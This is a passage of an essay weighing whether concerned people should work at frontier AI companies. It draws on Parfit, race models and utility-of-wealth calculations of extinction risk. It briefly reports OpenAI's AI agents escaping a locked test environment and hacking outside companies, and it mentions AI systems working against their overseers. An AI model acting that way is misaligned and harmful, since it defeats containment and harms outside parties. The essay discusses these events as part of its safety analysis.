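Even if each employee's effect is tiny, the employees together build the system. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described five "mistakes in moral mathematics" that people make about cases like this, and three of them apply directly to AI staff.

Crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves can misstate how much one person changes. Suppose four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that works a lift, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten other people alone. An equal share for each of five rescuers is 20 lives, which suggests that the fifth person should join. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, and the ten others would die. If only three people had come, a fourth would save all 100 miners by joining, though an equal share would be only 25. The estimate that one more researcher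 adds one part in 6,000 to AI progress is also an equal share, so it could be too high or too low for the same reason.

Another mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit imagined nuclear engineers who disregard any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors had 1,000 components each, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days. Small chances matter when the stakes are very high or when people take them very often, and both are true of work on frontier AI.

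People also ignore effects spread too thinly to notice. Parfit asked his readers to imagine a thousand wounded men in a desert and a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but together the pints relieve the men's thirst. The small rise in risk from one researcher's work is just as hard for any one person to notice, but it affects everyone alive.

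In 1984 Parfit thought that we sometimes have to judge an act by what a whole group does together. He later withdrew this view, and argued in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that it is enough to consider the effects of single acts, provided we count the small ones. The relevant effect is the marginal one, the difference one more contribution makes, which may not equal the average. If a cart carrying water to thirsty people is already full, an extra pint spills and helps nobody. An AI company may be in a similar position if it has more good ideas than computing power to test them, because a new researcher then mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

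Marginal effects can also add up to much less than the effect of the group. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is 82 million expected deaths, or 16,400 per employee. If the company could always find a replacement who is 90% as good and would otherwise work outside AI, each employee adds only 1,640 expected deaths. Across all 5,000 employees, that comes to 8.2 million, a tenth of the total. The sum falls short because each employee's figure assumes that everybody else stays, and the company could not find 5,000 good replacements at once. So each employee can be right that leaving would change little, even though it would change a great deal if they all left.

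On Parfit's later view, an employee who expects the others to stay should use the smaller figure. But an employee can also persuade the others. In 1984 Parfit discussed promises that take effect only if everyone else makes them too, and he thought large groups would rarely manage unanimity. A lower threshold would be easier to reach. For example, researchers could each promise to stop capabilities work only once 500 of them had signed. The July 2026 letter committed its signatories to much less, since it only asked the government to act.

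### When similar people make the same choice

People who worry about AI often read the same arguments and have similar training, so one person's decision is evidence about what others like them will decide. Philosophers disagree about whether this evidence should affect the expected-value calculation. Under causal decision theory, the calculation includes only what a choice causes, while under evidential decision theory it also includes what the choice is evidence of, such as the decisions of people who reason alike but never communicate.

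Suppose 200 other engineers reason much as you do, and each is five percentage points more likely to take a job like yours if you take it than if you don't. On the evidential view, you should then count your joining as about 11 additional people joining, including you. If each brings the same benefit and the same harm, the total benefit and the total harm are both 11 times as large, which can't turn a good choice into a bad one.

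Correlation between people's decisions can reverse the answer when the effect per person is different for a group than for one person alone. In the most favourable case above, a single engineer added 82 expected deaths and did other good worth 100 lives. If 11 engineers turned the jobs down together, the company might have to go further down its list and hire people who were only 80% as productive. Joining would then add 164 expected deaths per person, and the net value per person would fall from a gain of 18 lives to a loss of 64. Someone who accepts the evidential view should therefore ask what happens when the whole group joins. On the causal view, the group matters only as far as one person's example influences it. That influence is probably small for most applicants and rather larger for a well-known researcher who publishes their reasons.

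The same problem affects safety work if the first few researchers on a topic achieve more than the next few. Carlsmith took seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, which could lead people in the field to think alike and be less willing to criticise the company. He joined knowing he would add to this concentration, because he thought Anthropic was a better place to do the particular work he wanted to do.

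### When AI does part of the research

In 2026, AI systems did a growing share of the research at AI companies, which could make an employee matter less or more. If AI agents can do most of the work of someone who leaves, they are in effect the replacement. If the replacement is 99% as productive as the employee rather than 90%, the expected deaths the employee adds in the most favourable case fall from 82 to about 8. But if the agents need people to choose problems and check results, each employee may direct several times as much work as before. If that quadruples the job's effect and the next candidate is still 90% as good, the employee adds 328 expected deaths.

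The lower figure probably fits people who mainly carry out tasks others set, and the higher one fits those who decide what the agents work on. The same is true of safety staff. If agents do three times as much research as a team of 100 people, someone who persuades the company to move 1% of the agents' effort from capabilities to safety has redirected the equivalent of three researchers' work, which could easily matter more than that person's own research.

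Automation also weakens the case for taking a capabilities job now to build skills for safety work later. That plan requires those skills to stay useful for several years, and many Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to do most of their current job by 2030.

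## Whether a more careful company lowers the risk

Many people at AI companies defend their work by arguing that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and that it will go better if careful people like those at their company are among the builders. If their company does lower the risk, Carlsmith's rule supports their working there, because employees who strengthen what the company is already doing would lower the risk too. But to know whether it does, they have to compare the world with one in which the company never existed, which is much harder than guessing who would fill a vacant post.

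### "Someone else will build it"

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made an early version of the argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

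In 2021, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic for a similar reason. Former employees told Nolan that the group mainly thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Musk started a third company, xAI, in 2023. Even if all these founders were right to think they would be more careful than the company they were worried about, they still added three companies to the race.

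Amodei (2026) gives the current version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that if careful people don't build AI, humanity will lose the benefits or authoritarian powers will build it instead.

Even if somebody was bound to build powerful AI, the founders could still affect when it arrived. Predicting that AI is coming anyway is less of an excuse for people who helped make it come sooner. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google only hurried to release a chatbot after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a hit in late 2022. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful role in speeding up AI, and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models at OpenAI as an example.

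Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would be 30% without the careful company. If the company exists, it has a 25% chance of being the first to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Its system would carry a 20% risk, while its rivals' systems would still carry 30%. The total risk is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 30%, or 27.5%. But the extra competitor also makes everyone hurry. If hurrying adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, the world would have been safer without the careful company.

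If the company's example also leads its rivals to cut their risk from 30% to 26%, total risk falls to 24.5% before counting the risk added by hurrying. The company therefore lowers the risk overall unless hurrying adds more than 5.5 percentage points. In this example, the company lowers the risk more by influencing its rivals than by possibly beating them, because the rivals will probably get there first.

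### What a leading company can do for safety

Amodei also thinks a careful company lowers the risk mainly by changing its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the theory behind Anthropic a "Race to the Top", and says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract staff whom other companies also want. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

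He says Anthropic can do more to get other companies to be careful when it leads the field, but admits that leading also speeds the field up. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says it has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Holden Karnofsky gave a fuller defence in July 2025, in an interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that year. He is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and said he was not neutral. He thought humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could, and gave roughly even odds of things going well if people remained reckless.

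He described three ways a company can reduce the risk, all of which work better, or only work, if it has some of the best models. It can invent safety measures that a company can use while staying competitive, so that others have little reason to refuse them. It can make responsibility an advantage in recruiting, which may lead rivals to develop their own measures. And it can tell the world what powerful models do in tests and in ordinary use, which is valuable even if no other company changes its behaviour.

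The model for the cheap measures was a campaign for farm animals that Open Philanthropy had funded. Campaigners asked grocers and restaurant chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, rather than trying to get factory farming banned. Many companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. Karnofsky thought perhaps half or more had kept their pledges. He said that such campaigns make a situation better without making it good, and that the risk from AI could not become low without government policy.

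Rivals are more likely to copy a careful company's safety measures if doing so puts them at little competitive disadvantage. A rival can add a filter that blocks dangerous requests without falling behind, but it could lose its lead if it copied a six-month delay.

### Would it help if the careful people stopped?

People who object to working at a frontier company often compare the AI race to littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone held back. Karnofsky said the comparison fails because too many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and so don't want to slow down. If Anthropic left the race, he expected these developers to be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win.

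He then considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thought progress would slow slightly, which he would welcome, but the people left in charge would care less about safety, and the result would be worse overall. He also rejected the argument from correlated decisions, because his choice to leave would be almost no evidence that the people he worries about would leave too.

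His prediction of a slight slowdown is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic is important enough to change how its rivals behave. Both can be true if investors and engineers would quickly move to other companies but nobody else would do the safety work. That may be right if only one company leaves. It is less convincing if everyone who shares his fears leaves, because by 2026 that group seemed to include many of the most senior people at two of the leading companies.

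There is also evidence against Karnofsky's view that rivals would never slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis voiced support after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Umoh (2026) reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Altman also suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action. Voicing support doesn't commit these leaders to slowing down, and other developers may still refuse. But if several leaders would slow down provided the others did, the race is closer to the littering case than Karnofsky thought in 2025.

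### Why Carlsmith joined anyway

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay is unusual because it defends working at Anthropic while granting most of the case against it. He believes Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

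He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and concluded that it amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Luck would mean that superintelligent systems turn out to be controllable without major scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to make those advances very quickly, using AI systems that they barely understand and that might be working against them. Marks, writing from inside the company, described much the same plan. He wrote that the plan, so far as there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align current systems.

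Carlsmith warns that people can abuse the one defence he accepts for building superintelligence, for example by saying that they want to be part of the action and that others will build it anyway. He supports what he calls capability restraint, in which countries and companies make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until they know far better how to do it safely. He thinks this is a clear solution to the problem in principle.

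Carlsmith argues that the restraint Anthropic wants from everyone doesn't require it to stop at once, because reasoning from what everyone should do works only among people whose decisions are linked. Some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's stopping would not be part of a general stop. This is Karnofsky's point again, and it is weaker to the extent that rivals have since become willing to slow down together. Carlsmith does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out by itself and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. The essay doesn't specify what would show that the time had come, so an employee who relies on this possibility would need to set their own conditions.

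His reasons for thinking Anthropic probably does more good than harm resemble Karnofsky's, with a few additions, such as the possibility that the company will switch to large amounts of automated alignment research at the right moment and sound the alarm if necessary. He is skeptical that the company would do these things if they crippled its business. He feels worse about the current field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that one has to consider what all its staff would be doing instead. If several hundred safety researchers would otherwise be spread across rivals, governments and nonprofits, the world without Anthropic might look better than it does at first.

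None of this is decisive for him, as long as his own work helps. He knows people who do valuable safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful. He doesn't try to settle in general whether it is morally permissible to work at a harmful institution, even when the consequences are good, but his intuition is that it is right for at least some of the people he knows.

Carlsmith also considers an objection to his own job, helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave. Most of the danger may come from systems that disobey such a document, and better instructions would not help with those. He gives this objection some weight but answers that even an obedient system could be dangerous if its instructions were badly written, that the line between obeying and disobeying is blurry, and that the instructions also affect other risks, such as people using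 AI to seize power.

Joining a company may also make it harder to criticise the industry in public. Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he could no longer do the public writing he wanted, he would take that as a strong reason to leave. He thinks people who want capability restraint can also work for it from inside a company, since companies can support regulation and publish credible evidence of danger.

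Marks also stays because of the good he hopes his own work will do. Neither his argument nor Carlsmith's requires Anthropic to be good for the world, provided their work would not otherwise happen and does not mainly help the company move faster. An engineer who makes models more capable, or a salesperson whose sales fund the next model, can't easily make this argument. The good they do comes through the company's success, so their case for staying depends almost entirely on the company's overall effect.

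### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

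The higher μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Everyone chooses the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its system is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

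s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With five teams (n = 5), full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls by half, the safety level doubles to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they have the least chance of winning safely. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, which is just enough to keep the second team from trying to overtake it by lowering its own safety.

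The formulas give these risks of disaster at full enmity:

| Number of teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All are public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger group is less likely to be weak.

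More information about capabilities also tends to raise the risk. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has less reason to take risks. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. With two teams and both enmity (e) and the importance of capability (μ) at 0.5, the risk is 50% when no capabilities are known, 67% when all are public, and 78% when each team knows only its own.

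### What the model means for a careful company

A founder who enters the race out of concern for safety adds a team, which usually raises the risk in this model. The founder's motive can raise it further, because someone who believes a rival's AI would probably be disastrous has a high e by definition and will accept more risk to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem, the Saviour's Trap, in which competitors differ in how safe they think they are, and the ones who trust themselves most have an extra reason to get there first. This can happen without bad faith, because teams that invest different amounts in safety may reasonably expect different results.

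The model also contains the best argument for a careful leader. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a team that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.2 without losing the race, while one that is 0.8 ahead can choose 0.8. A lead therefore lets a careful company take more precautions and still win, but without a lead, extra precautions only lower its score and let another company win.

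Armstrong and his co-authors left out much that matters to Anthropic's case. Every team in their model has the same enmity, and no team can teach the others a way to be safe that slows them down less. If Anthropic publishes a technique that lets a rival make its system safer without slowing down, it reduces the tradeoff between safety and speed for everyone, and the 2013 formulas don't capture this. They do capture, at least in spirit, Amodei's admission that leading speeds up the field, since the rivals close behind have the most to gain by cutting corners.

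*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads to unsafe development, which fits this worry. In a simplified form of its game, two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each. A player who cuts corners against a safe rival earns about 122 if no disaster follows and nothing if one does, so cutting corners gives the higher expected score unless the chance of disaster is above about 51%. Between 51% and 92%, each player does best by matching the choice they expect from the other.

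The economists Fudenberg and Koh found a similar range in a model where two firms can change speed at any time and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the danger is low, and only restraint lasts when it is high. In between, either can persist. A careful company in that range may be able to move both firms from racing to restraint by convincing its rival that it will pause whenever the rival does, which is a more hopeful role than winning the race.

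Secrecy makes that role harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. The 2013 result that information is dangerous seems to contradict this because it comes from a different model. Armstrong and his co-authors let each team choose its safety level only once, so discovering a close rival can only add pressure, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and react. Real companies can do both, so openness probably helps most when it comes with an agreement to slow down.

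In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how far restraint by one company falls short. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety and research while AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving early but counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, racing companies finish in 18 months, while a common limit on research would extend this to 69 months.

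That scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies race, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common limit cuts the risk to about 4%. If all three companies kept racing but spent a quarter of their computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only to 54%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up with time. If that assumption is roughly right, a company that persuades everyone to slow down does far more good than one that persuades everyone to spend more on safety.

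In the same scenario, a small delay is valuable if the whole industry shares it. One extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to expect some effect like this outside the model too. Racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of ability, and it makes their risk assessments less useful because new systems soon replace the ones they assessed.

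### What rivals have copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more powerful models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This looks like the Race to the Top, and Anthropic probably sped up the spread of these policies. But the British government had also asked AI companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the nonprofit METR had helped develop the idea. It is less clear how much safer the policies made anyone, because companies can rewrite them.

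In February 2026 Anthropic itself abandoned a unilateral commitment in its policy, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* recounts. Unilateral commitments, which bind a company whatever its rivals do, matter most to the influence argument because they would make a careful company behave differently when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith had discussed earlier complaints, including that Anthropic weakened a rule on protecting its models from theft so that it no longer covered employees with access to them. He thought those changes might well have been reasonable, but that they showed the limits of voluntary policies as competition intensifies.

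Carlsmith also looked into whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. There is some evidence that early investors had this impression, and the company did once hold back, to its real disadvantage. He would count a broken promise against Anthropic. Sincere reluctance that later gave way seems less serious to him, though either would be evidence that the company will give way under pressure in the future.

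A more recent example is the use of outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026 without waiting for others, and called it the key step for checking any promise to slow down. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November. Between the two announcements, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. OpenAI may therefore have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

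### The staff letter and the slowdown

The rivals' interest in slowing down also has more than one possible cause. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. Anthropic's call may have made it easier for others to sign it, but the accident probably helped too.

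Staff of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines also signed the letter (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The proposed tools are meant for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's statement of support, which thezvi reprints, likewise puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Marks, who signed the letter, wrote more urgently that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's purpose.

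The letter is evidence that concerned employees can act together across companies while keeping their jobs, which supports the influence argument. But the employees did not say what they would do if the government failed to act, so the letter is not yet evidence that they can slow anything down.

Amodei made his own case for a slowdown in September. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a badly aligned group of systems might do. He now thinks that even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic acted alone on only the first of the three steps he proposed, letting in the evaluators.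 Limits on speed would need other companies and governments to agree.

In November Anthropic went a little further. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it had held back training. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Six weeks is less than 3% of the gap between racing and the common limit in Gan's main scenario, but it is more than a statement of support. The news doesn't seem to have alarmed investors, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026).

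Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought it did not go nearly far enough. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants American developers to pause as soon as possible and their government to seek an agreement with China. Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, a careful American company with a lead might provide most of the time needed. If it takes ten, no company's lead is long enough, and Anthropic's effect on the risk depends on whether it makes an international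 agreement more likely.

### Is Anthropic the most dangerous company?

Some people who care about safety think Anthropic has made things worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction.

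An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show that a business can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The spokesperson restated Anthropic's aims but didn't address Adler's claim about what is likely to happen.

Adler's claim could be true even if Anthropic lowers the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 25% without Anthropic. With Anthropic, there is a 60% chance that it is first to build a dangerous system and a 40% chance that a rival is. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic is first and 25% if a rival is. Anthropic then accounts for 12 percentage points of risk and all its rivals together for 10, so the total falls to 22%. Anthropic would still be the company most likely to get everyone killed, mainly because it is ahead. But if its presence also makes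 everyone hurry enough to add four points, the total would be 26%, slightly higher than without it.

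## What the money is worth to the person who earns it

Whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk hardly affects what a job there is worth to someone who only wants the money, though it matters a great deal to everyone else. Shares are worthless if nobody is left to spend the proceeds, so a 10% chance of such a catastrophe reduces the expected value of shares their owner means to keep by about a tenth. It reduces the expected value of a pension from any other employer by the same proportion, so an AI job that pays ten times as much as the alternative still pays ten times as much after allowing for the danger. Someone who sells their shares early can also enjoy the money before anything goes wrong.

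If a catastrophe does kill everyone, the employee would almost certainly have died in it even if they had not taken the job. Suppose their work raises the risk from 10% to 10.00001%. If a catastrophe then happens, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that it would not have happened without them.

### One dollar and 8.2 billion dollars

Economists put a price on that extra danger by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Estimates for the United States are typically about $10 million per life.

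A job that adds one in ten million to everyone's risk therefore costs its holder $10 million × 0.0000001, or $1. Suppose the job's equity leaves the holder $5 million better off after tax than the best alternative would. That is well below the average Anthropic employee's holding at the offer price, but it is five million times the cost. Someone who cares about ten relatives and friends as much as about themselves would put the cost at $11.

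The same risk causes 820 expected deaths across the world. At the American figure of $10 million each, that is a loss of $8.2 billion, or 1,640 times what the employee gains. The method gives lower values in poorer countries, because people there can afford to pay less for safety, but even at $100,000 a life the loss would be $82 million, still more than the employee gains.

| Risk the job adds for everyone | Cost to the job's holder | Cost to humanity |
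|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 billion | a tenth of a cent | $8.2 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | $820 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 | $8.2 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $820 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $82 trillion |

In every row, $5 million is far more than the cost to the holder but less than the cost to humanity. If the money were the job's only benefit, the break-even risk for humanity would be about one in 16 billion.

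Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it an externality. A factory owner who pollutes a river gets all the profit but bears only a little of the harm. An AI company employee's share of the harm from a global catastrophe is smaller still, at one part in 8.2 billion. Securities law required Anthropic to warn the people who bought its shares about the risk to humanity, but DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that nobody asked other people, who can't "buy out of the downside".

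Taxes and lawsuits, which governments often use to deal with externalities, don't work well here. Nobody can measure the risk that one employee adds, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to sue. That leaves rules that restrict what companies do beforehand, and the employee's own concern for other people.

### Why people who care still take the risk

In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argued that people who strongly want humanity to survive could still knowingly build or use systems that endanger it. One of her examples is a person who needs legal help and can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. The person believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about that. But one purchase adds very little to the problem, and the person won't pay an extra $9,900 to avoid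 it.

Her other example is close to a senior employee's position. Someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call the project off. They believe that models above some size will threaten humanity's existence, and they put the chance that this one is large enough at 1%. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing that future counts for less than a tenth of a career. They would lose more than that by calling off the project.

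The person in this example isn't purely selfish. The trouble is that "a lot" turns out to mean less than ten careers, when more than 8 billion people are at stake. The job in the table allows a similar check. Anyone who takes it for the $5 million alone is accepting 820 expected deaths, which values each stranger's life at no more than about $6,100. Few people would endorse that figure if asked, though many act on something like it. As Grace notes, few people give away much of their money, even though it would do more good for someone poorer. (Causing a death may be worse than failing to prevent one, which would make the engineer's choice harder to defend than the ordinary person's.)

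Grace also thought such choices would be common because the danger might arrive decades after the decisions that caused it. That reason has weakened for AI staff who expect a catastrophe within ten years, because it would kill them too. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca that "if it kills everybody, it will kill the investors", along with the people who own the companies.

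Krueger is right about the project as a whole, since a selfish person who alone decided whether anyone built superintelligence would be staking their own life on the decision. But a single employee's decision barely changes their own risk of death. Even if all the staff decided together, nearly all the expected harm would fall on other people. Suppose Anthropic as a whole raised the risk by one percentage point. That would mean 53 expected deaths among its 5,300 employees, a loss of $530 million at $10 million per death, compared with equity worth $232.5 billion at the offer price. Worldwide, it would mean 82 million expected deaths, or a loss of $820 trillion. Self-preservation would begin to restrain the staff only at much larger risks. How large depends on how much people who already have a lot of money would benefit from more.

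### How much more money can be worth

An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where utility means well-being, and they often describe how fast the value falls with a number, γ (gamma). Each time someone's spending doubles, another dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The case where γ is 1 is called logarithmic, or log, utility.

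Suppose an engineer with $1 million gains $5 million, and then another $5 million. With log utility, the second gain is worth about a third as much as the first. With γ at 2, the second gain is worth about an eleventh as much, and no total gain, however large, would be worth more than 1.2 times the first $5 million.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this idea to ask how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the utility of being dead at zero and writes the utility of a year of life as:

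u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, or what a person spends on living. With log utility, log c replaces the last term. The constant ū makes life worth having in the model, and Jones chooses it to fit how people value their lives today. He values the life of a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left at $10 million, so a year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average American consumption of $40,000.

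If average consumption today is set to 1 and γ is 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 now and would have a utility of 7 (ū) with infinite wealth. An average American with these preferences should therefore turn down unlimited riches if accepting them carried more than a one in seven (14%) chance of immediate death. If γ is 3, the highest acceptable risk is about 8%. Log utility has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune could justify any risk short of certain death.

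These limits are close to some AI staff's estimates of the total risk. Someone with a γ of 3 who believed Hubinger's 10% should choose never building AI over building it now, even if AI would make them infinitely rich. But the job in the table adds only one in ten million to the risk, which is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than either limit. Diminishing marginal utility therefore weakens the selfish case for building AI but has almost no effect on the selfish case for working on it.

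It also means that people should grow more cautious as they get rich. Someone who already spends ten times the American average has a utility of 6.9 when γ is 2, and shouldn't accept more than a 1.4% chance of death for any amount of extra money. For this person, an added one-in-ten-million risk of death would be as bad as losing about $110, instead of $1.

The effect should be strongest for founders. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares. A founder who gives away 80% of that, as all seven have pledged, keeps about $4 billion at the offer price, and another billion would hardly change how they live. Founders also affect the risk much more than ordinary employees do. A founder who cared only about personal consumption and survival should therefore want the company to be very careful. One who wants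 to win, or to shape what comes after, may not, because those goals need not lose their appeal the way additional money does.

### What Jones's model accepts for society

Jones mainly studied what a whole society should do. In his first model, running a powerful AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop at any point and keep the level of consumption it has reached. It should continue as long as the benefit of another year's growth outweighs the risk of extinction, which is the case until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and extra money becomes less useful to them.

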